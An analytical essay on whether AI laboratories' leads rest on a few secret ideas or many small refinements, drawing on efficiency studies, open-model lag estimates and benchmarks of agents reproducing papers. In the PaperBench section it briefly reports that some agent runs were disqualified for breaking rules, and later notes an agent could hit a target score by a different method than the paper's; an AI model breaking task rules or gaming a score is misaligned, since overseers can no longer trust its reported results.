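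Progress in the contest to train a small GPT-2 quickly seems to have come from many small improvements, since the average record made training only about 4.6% faster. KataGo's advantage over Facebook's Go program also came from several moderate gains. The largest of the six that Wu measured was a factor of 1.65, so a rival that learned only that technique would have cut a fiftyfold advantage to about thirtyfold.

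A laboratory's eightfold lead from forty small refinements is hard to steal only if the refinements are spread across many people and programs, or if using them takes skill. If they are all settings in one file, a thief who copies the file gets the whole lead.

### Two published ideas behind most of the past gains

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which changes made language models more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Ho and colleagues had estimated the total gain at about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models and changed one component at a time, such as the optimizer or the activation function. Most changes improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5.

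Combining the changes, including the move from the older LSTM design to the transformer, improved efficiency 7.9-fold, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Some of the gains evidently overlap, so a rival that already uses several good methods may gain less from a leaked method than its inventors did.

This left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so the team tested whether some changes matter more at larger scale. It trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters, and fitted these formulas:

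transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2/C^0.093

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7/C^0.067.

C is the compute, and 1.9 is the loss that remains however much compute a model gets. Ten times as much compute cuts the loss above 1.9 by about 19% for a transformer but only 14% for an LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

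Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the training budgets of 2023 and got a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The transformer contributed a factor of 352. Chinchilla's balance between model size and training text contributed a factor of 3.7, assuming developers had previously followed an older rule. Everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6. Because these gains multiply, their shares are best compared on a logarithmic scale. The transformer accounts for log 352 / log 3,360 ≈ 72% of the total, and the transformer and Chinchilla's balance together account for 88%.

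The total depends on extrapolating from the largest transformers, which took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, to the 2023 budget, which was about 60,000 times that. When the team changed the difference between the two exponents by 25%, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, though the two ideas still accounted for most of it. Ho and colleagues had used a statistical model of published results and credited the transformer with only about 20% of the gains, but they noted that this could be too low.

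If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a few large ideas explain most of the progress. But Google published the transformer in 2017 and DeepMind published the Chinchilla result in 2022, so neither gives one leading company an advantage over another today. A company that already uses both can gain only from other changes, which were small in these experiments. Many such changes also don't work as well in other people's code.

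A company could still have an unpublished idea that becomes valuable only at large scale. A rival that stole it and tried it on a small model might see no benefit and discard it. Similarly, DeepSeek's early reinforcement-learning trials on small general models brought no real improvement. The company with the most compute would be best placed to discover and use such an idea.

OpenAI's o1 relied on a large secret, but DeepSeek matched its mathematics scores in about four months. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth as much as ten times the pretraining compute, which is more than two years of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated.

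Gundlach and colleagues did not test different training data, which may be the largest omission. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) compared improvements in model recipes from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo 2 with improvements in public datasets over a similar period. They write that a naive reading of their result would credit better data with most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also considers data quality a possible source of most software progress.

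A lead that comes from better data could rest on a few secrets or on many small skills. One of the newer datasets relies on a classifier that predicts which text will improve a model, an idea that can be explained in one sentence. But building a good dataset also involves many decisions about extraction and filtering. If the dataset leaks or its makers release it, a rival benefits from those decisions without learning how to make them.

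### The MIT study of "secret sauce"

The experiments on small models show what known techniques can do, but not how much better one company is than another. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated this from 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their main measure was the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, with an adjustment for guessing. They fitted this equation:

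ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect.

The left side is the log-odds of the score. Ten times more compute raises it by 0.789, which takes a model from 50% to about 69%. The period effect measures progress that all developers share, and the developer effect measures how much better or worse one company's models do than expected from their compute and date. The model effect is the remaining difference that the other terms don't explain.

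Any effect can also be expressed as a saving in compute:

compute factor = 10^(effect / 0.789).

The period effect for the last nine months of the data is 0.692, which means a developer in early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute for the same score. The table gives the compute factors for the ten main developers, compared with a group of small developers. The ranges are rough 95% intervals based on the published standard errors, treating the slope of 0.789 as exact.

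| Developer | Compute factor | Rough range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | 41–92 |
| Microsoft | 61 | 37–99 |
| 01.AI | 23 | 9–57 |
| xAI | 13 | 0.2–950 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2–550 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.2–380 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 | 2–22 |
| Google | 6 | 2–19 |
| Meta | 5 | 1–23 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 0.6–8 |

The figure of 61 therefore compares Nvidia and Microsoft with small developers, not one frontier laboratory with another. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too uncertain to establish any advantage. None of the three had a model in the smaller half of the main developers' models, so the regression has little basis for separating their skill from their compute.

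The ranking also changes with the sample. In a separate regression on the 61 larger models from these companies, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic rank in the top three and Nvidia comes last. OpenAI's estimated advantage over DeepSeek is about fourfold, but OpenAI's standard error alone is larger than the difference.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The best model scored 30.2% in their first period (Llama 2 70B) and 84.6% in their last (GPT-4.5), a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. According to their regression, compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while GPT-4.5 lost 1.3 because it did worse than expected from OpenAI's other models.

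OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's compute, so the study uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. This is eight times Epoch AI's speculative figure for Grok 4, a later model. If the estimate is ten times too high, compute's contribution falls to about 2.1, which would still explain most of the gain, and much of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency disappears.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without these outside estimates, which left DeepSeek-V3 as the best model in the last period. But they put its compute at 10^25.8 operations, about 19 times Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴. They probably counted all its parameters, though it uses only some of them for each token. With Epoch AI's figure and the same slope, compute explains only about 0.5 of DeepSeek-V3's 1.8-point gain in log-odds over Llama 2 70B, or roughly a quarter. The paper's table gives the total gain as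 2.5, but that is the figure for GPT-4.5. A proper correction would require a new regression, but their reanalysis supports the 80–90% much less than it seems to. The same error may also have put DeepSeek at the bottom of the ranking.

Methods clearly mattered a lot below the frontier. Among the main developers, the compute of the smallest model that could score 15% fell about fiftyfold, and developer effects and shared progress contributed about equally to the drop. Results were similar on a second test, of difficult mathematics. But the study excludes reasoning models, so it misses the largest change in methods since 2024.

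The developer effect also can't show whether a company has a few secrets or many skills. Mertens and colleagues use "secret sauce" for many things, including fine-tuning methods, good datasets, teacher models and engineering skill. If a company distils a small model from a large one, the compute figure covers only the small model's training. Leaving out the large model's compute makes the company look more efficient than it is.

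The differences within companies are nearly as large as those between them. After allowing for compute, date and developer, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. A company that applied the same few tricks to everything would probably have more uniform results. But a model specialized for another purpose would also look inefficient on a general exam, and errors in the compute figures widen the spread.

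### What makes an insight easy to pass on

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, examined what companies would need to protect. It defines algorithmic insights as techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The definition includes methods for pretraining, post-training and running finished models, but excludes model weights, raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public.

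The paper lists four properties that affect how easily an insight can leak. The examples in the table come partly from the paper's own study and partly from published training runs.

| Property | More likely to leak | Less likely to leak |
|---|---|---|
| Size and complexity | The clipping limit for DeepSeek's R1, a single number | A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access | A method that engineers across the company need | A method that only a small research team needs |
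| Medium | A design document | An engineer's sense that a loss curve looks wrong |
| Visibility from outside | The fact that o1 reasons at length before it answers | A training trick that leaves no sign in the model's behaviour |

An insight is also worth more to a rival if it works on other models and hardware. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter was useful to many developers, whereas the attention threshold chosen for Kimi K2 might harm a different model. An insight is worth less if someone else will soon discover it or a better method will soon replace it.

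Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. The transformer's attention mechanism was enormously valuable, yet someone could explain it in a phone call. This is a judgement from a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts, not a measurement. Testing it would require rating many insights for value and complexity, including the dull engineering improvements that people rarely remember. Gundlach and colleagues' results are consistent with it for the most valuable insights, since their two largest gains came from ideas that can be stated briefly.

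A short idea can still take great effort to use, and to find, as Chinchilla's simple rule did. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also point out that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with enough compute, data and engineering talent. For a company that has all three, the recipe may be worth more than a stolen model, because it can improve every model the company trains afterwards.

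They add that the same insight often exists in several forms. A training recipe may be in code, internal documents and its developers' memories. A thief who takes the code gets many small settings. A departing engineer may remember only the important ones but know why the company chose them.

### What a four-month lag measures

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so these models give some idea of how quickly companies outside the closed laboratories catch up. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average from January 2023 to October 2025 had been three months.

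For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This method favors the open model when the scores are uncertain. If the open model must score higher than the closed one, the lag rises to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, which is nearly seven months at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

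Other measures give a similar spread. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months for cyber skills and about seven months on a test using photos of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which fits Epoch AI's warning about tuning to the tests.

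None of these figures measures know-how alone. Developers of open models often have less compute, which lengthens the lag. Distillation from closed models shortens it, and closed companies shorten the measured lag when they keep their best models private. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, came out almost six months after GPT-5 and scored 1.8 points lower, but Kimi used about an eleventh of the compute by Epoch AI's estimates, which are speculative for GPT-5. Moonshot may have been unusually skilled, or it may have learned from other companies' models or tuned Kimi K2.5 to the tests.

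A steady four-month lag is also consistent with both explanations. Rivals could be learning each large secret about four months late, or they could be accumulating small improvements as fast as the leaders but four months behind. Sudden changes in the gap would be more informative than its average. If the gap shrank suddenly after a method became public, that method probably mattered a lot.

### How to tell the two apart

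Researchers could look for similar jumps in a company's efficiency. A trick that doubled efficiency should improve all the company's later models by about that much, whereas many small refinements would improve them gradually. Mertens and colleagues' developer effect can't show either pattern because it stays constant for the whole period.

Their data are also too noisy. A 41-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles implies a standard deviation of about 0.63 on a logarithmic scale, if the scatter follows a bell curve. A factor of two is only 0.30 on that scale. To find a difference of two standard errors, a researcher would need

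2 × (2 × 0.63 / 0.30)² ≈ 35

models before the discovery and another 35 after it. The study has only 122 models from all ten main developers together.

A laboratory could get a much clearer answer by removing one method at a time from its own recipe and measuring how much more compute it then needs to reach the same performance, as Wu did with KataGo. Because the methods' gains overlap, it should also add each method separately to a recipe like its rivals'. If two or three methods accounted for most of the advantage, the lead would come from a few secrets. The laboratory would have to run the important tests near full scale, or it could miss a method that helps only large models.

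Even a long list of small gains might be easy to copy, so the laboratory would also need to test whether written instructions are enough. It could give several teams the same data, compute, and complete code and documents, but let only some of them talk to the engineers who wrote the material. If the teams without that access did as well as the others, the lead would consist of concealed knowledge, however many pieces it had. If they fell behind and caught up only after talking to the engineers, the written material must have left out something important, as the articles on the TEA laser did.

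## AI agents that reproduce papers

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it write code, run it, read the output and try again. An agent rebuilding a result from a paper is in much the same position as a team that can't talk to the original engineers, but it can make many attempts cheaply. In the example of the twelve open choices, thirteen runs were enough if the choices didn't interact, and an agent could do that many small runs overnight. If agents can find most missing details this way, know-how will protect a laboratory's lead for less time than it used to.

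### OpenAI's PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 20 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had highlighted in 2024. The agent had to read a paper and write all the code itself, without using the authors' code or anyone else's replication. The OpenAI team disqualified 10 of 646 runs for breaking these rules.

When the agent finishes, its program runs on a fresh computer. A language model then marks the result against a rubric, a tree of requirements that the team wrote with one of the paper's authors. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail items, each checking whether the code looks right, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper's. Each requirement's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. If one contribution has a weight of 3 and scores 60%, and another has a weight of 1 and scores 20%, the replication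 scores (3 × 60 + 1 × 20)/4 = 50%. In a separate check, the automatic marker agreed with human experts on 83% of items.

PaperBench gives agents clarifications from the papers' authors along with the papers, so it doesn't fully test whether a paper is sufficient on its own. An outsider with only the paper would have had to guess some of what the clarifications explain.

PaperBench, published in April 2025, tested whether AI agents could reproduce machine-learning papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0%, OpenAI's o1 13.2%, and four other models less than 10%. Many agents stopped early, and o1 rose to 24.4% when the researchers prevented this and changed its instructions. The researchers also recruited eight people who had a doctorate in machine learning or were working on one. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts reached 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 averaged 26.6%.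 O1 was ahead at first but barely improved after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day.

*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes AiScientist, a system designed to make later attempts build on earlier ones. Its specialized agents keep plans, logs and diagnoses of failures in shared files. With the Chinese model GLM-5, AiScientist scored 33.7% on the full benchmark. A simple agent with the same model scored 22.6%, and OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 scored 29.5%. Removing the shared files lowered AiScientist's score by 6.4 points. Agents evidently benefit from records of earlier attempts, as OPT's engineers did from their logbook.

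Stronger models have come out since, so 33.7% is not an upper limit. The cost has changed more than the score. Starace and colleagues estimated that a 12-hour attempt with o1 cost about $400 in model fees. Chen and colleagues report an average of about $12 per paper for AiScientist with GLM-5, though the two figures may not cover the same expenses.

Scores also varied widely by subject. AiScientist with GLM-5 averaged 53% on the three papers about probabilistic methods but only 20% on the four about reinforcement learning, the field in which Engstrom and colleagues found important details only in the code. But the reinforcement-learning papers may also have needed more computation than one processor could do in the 24 hours allowed.

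### Pseudocode and prose

The human contest to train a small GPT-2 quickly allows a more controlled test, because every record comes with its code and training time. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned it into 19 tasks at Meta. The agent starts with the code for one record and tries to match the next. Its score is the share of the speed-up it recovers:

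(old time − agent's time) / (old time − new record's time).

If the record fell from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent gets to 9.2, it has recovered 40%.

The agent works either without hints or with one or more of three: pseudocode outlining the change to the program, a description in plain language, and a short imitation paper. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. The table shows how OpenAI's o3-mini did with hints, across five ways of organizing its search.

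| Hint | Share of the speed-up recovered |
|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 40–43% |
| Description | 16–26% |
| Imitation paper | 12–25% |
| All three | 24–46% |

For o3-mini, the imitation papers lacked much of the useful information in the pseudocode for the same improvements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, did better with the imitation papers than with pseudocode in four of the five set-ups. A language model drafted the hints, and human authors might leave out different things.

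Zhao and colleagues then gave o3-mini all three hints and made it build on its own earlier code. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started the second task from the human code instead, it recovered about 60% of that speed-up. This is discouraging for a rival that hopes to rebuild a lead made of many small refinements, since each imperfect copy makes the next refinement harder to reproduce.

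Those were models from early 2025, and agents have since become much better at this kind of tuning. In 2026, the company Prime Intellect reported that its agents beat the human baseline in the speed-running contest (cited in Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). OpenAI uses its own version of the task, with a single H100 processor, and scores agents by the percentage they cut from the original training time. The best human solution scores 72.4%, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that two new models, Sol and Terra, improved substantially on GPT-5.5.

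In a second test, the agent has five hours to improve a small pretrained model by post-training. Sol and Terra again did better than GPT-5.5, but they often relied on a few strategies and could not reliably design a full post-training recipe. OpenAI is reporting on its own models, but it acknowledges that the small pretraining task does not show that a model could design and run pretraining at the frontier. Both tasks also give the agent a number to improve, and trial and error works best on tasks of this kind.

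### How PaperRepro fills the gaps

Li and colleagues, who built PaperRepro to write code from papers, treat reproducing a paper as a set of decisions. They call a decision tacit if the agent can't settle it from the paper alone but can with further sources. They add three sources in order: the code of cited papers, the output from running the agent's own attempt, and the code and results of many similar papers. They call a decision relational if the first source settles it, somatic if it isn't settled until the second is added, and collective if it isn't settled until the third.

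Five language-model reviewers rank the cited papers that have public code, and the system keeps the few most relevant. It sorts the components it needs into those it can reuse, those it must adapt and those it must write from scratch, then assembles a first version of the program. It runs the program, compares the result with the published one, edits the code and repeats.

For the third source, the system practises beforehand on 191 other papers, grouped by how similar their methods are. It records patterns that recur in about half or more of a group's papers and that improve its results on 30 further papers. Its early notes on one task covered basic engineering rules, and later ones covered training tricks and the design of the method. Given a new paper, it consults the notes from the closest groups.

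Li and colleagues tested the system on 40 papers from 2025 or later about recommendation systems, time series and networks of linked data. For each result, they calculated

gap = |official score − copy's score| / the larger of the two.

If the authors' program scores 0.80 and the copy 0.72, the gap is 10%. A program that doesn't run has a gap of 100%.

PaperRepro's average gap was 10.04%. With the same underlying model, Claude Opus 4.5, the average gap was 34.7% for AutoReproduce, the best of the earlier systems, and about 80% for a general-purpose agent. PaperRepro's gap ranged from 3.3% for long-term forecasting to 25.4% for anomaly detection.

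The team also removed one part of the system at a time.

| Version | Gap, recommendation | Gap, time series |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Without analysing and adapting cited code | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| Without notes from other papers | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Without selecting the relevant cited papers | 44.3% | 47.7% |
| Without running and revising | 49.6% | 52.3% |

Running and revising the program mattered most. But the parts depend on each other, so these figures are not separate shares of the missing knowledge. For recommendation papers, the four increases add up to about 109 points, although only 89 points separate the complete system from total failure.

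Without its notes from other papers, PaperRepro did slightly worse than AutoReproduce, whose gaps averaged 33.2% and 36.5% in these two fields. PaperRepro's whole advantage over the earlier system therefore seems to depend on practice with other papers. This fits Hugging Face's view that people learn to train models by doing it often, although some of the notes may be useful only for the datasets these fields share.

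The 10% figure needs some caution because the agent can see how far it is from the target score while it revises its program, so it could reach that score by a different method from the paper's. Human specialists rated the programs on fidelity to the method, correct settings and completeness. They gave them an average of 8.5 out of 10, compared with 6.2 for AutoReproduce's, so most of the programs were probably faithful.

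The model's training data may also have included some of the original code, since several of the test papers came out in January 2025, ten months before Claude Opus 4.5. This would inflate every system's results, so it casts more doubt on the 10% than on PaperRepro's lead over its competitors.

Recommendation and time-series research also suit PaperRepro's method unusually well. In these fields, it took or adapted more than 70% of its first version from the code of cited papers. Someone trying to copy a frontier model would find much less to borrow, because the leading companies keep most of the relevant code private.

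### Whether this is tacit knowledge in Collins's sense

Collins uses "somatic" for knowledge that belongs to the human body and brain, but Li and colleagues use it for details such as the order of an array's dimensions, the handling of very small numbers and the training schedule. An agent may need to run the program to discover these details, but anybody could then write them down. Most of them are more like the length of the lead in the laser example than the balance of a cyclist.

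PaperRepro's collective knowledge is also explicit, since it consists of written notes. Notes that one language model compiled improved other models' results, even when a smaller model wrote the notes and a larger one used them.

The definition also leaves out any decision that the agent can't settle even with all three sources. So even if PaperRepro recovered everything its designers call tacit, this would not refute Collins's claim that people have some knowledge they can't put into words. The remaining 10% gap might come from missing knowledge of that kind or from ordinary bugs.

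Under this definition, what counts as tacit depends on the reader. A stronger model might infer a setting from the paper that a weaker one has to find by experiment, so the same paper could contain less tacit knowledge each year as models improve. For a company's lead, this matters more than whether the knowledge is called tacit, since a rival needs only the result and not the original researchers' way of knowing it.

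### Good engineering and poor judgement

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a harder job, with no paper to follow. They found two teams whose finished papers were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received each team's research question, six days, $3,000 for model fees and access to processors. The original authors then reviewed what it produced.

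The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and checked their results. People fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. Nine out of 11 project collaborators had expected worse, predicting that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up when the results were weak. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

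Both agents could have run more trials, since each finished with over half of its model budget unspent. They lacked the judgement to tell which failures to take seriously. DeepSeek needed the same judgement when its reinforcement learning did little for small general models, and so did Checkhov when he kept adjusting a suspension for days.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. But another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, had nearly all the same faults.

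These results probably understate how much agents can help a company that is trying to catch up. Its agents can learn from a published paper which hypothesis worked, so they need less of the judgement that the tested agents lacked. They can also aim at a known score, as PaperRepro does, which the company that made the discovery could not do.

### The price of a trial

Agents make the labour of trial and error cheaper, but they don't reduce the computation each trial needs. Twenty three-minute runs on eight processors take 8 processor-hours, which cost $24 at the $3 an hour Karpathy used in his estimates. At the same price, SmolLM3's main run would cost about $830,000, and twenty full-size trials would cost $16.6 million. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate is right, Grok 4 took about 2,500 times as much compute as SmolLM3, so one trial of that size would cost roughly $2 billion.

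An agent working on a frontier model would therefore have to do most of its searching on small models, as human engineers do. Like them, it would risk choosing a change that helps the small model but fails on the large one, as HybridNorm did in the Tencent team's tests. An agent could run the small tests faster and log every one, but no number of them would have revealed HybridNorm's failure.

The leading companies can also use agents to discover methods. Suppose a leader finds r new methods a year and a rival takes T years to copy each one, so the leader is r × T methods ahead. If agents halve the time it takes to copy a method but also double the rate of discovery, the leader stays the same number of methods ahead, though each one gives it an advantage for only half as long.

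The leader's agents would also have better material. PaperRepro gained most of its advantage from related code and records of earlier attempts, and a large laboratory has years of both that outsiders have never seen. To make full use of them, the laboratory would need to record its failed runs and the reasons for its decisions in a form that agents can search. This archive would turn some of the staff's tacit knowledge into concealed knowledge, which a thief could copy.
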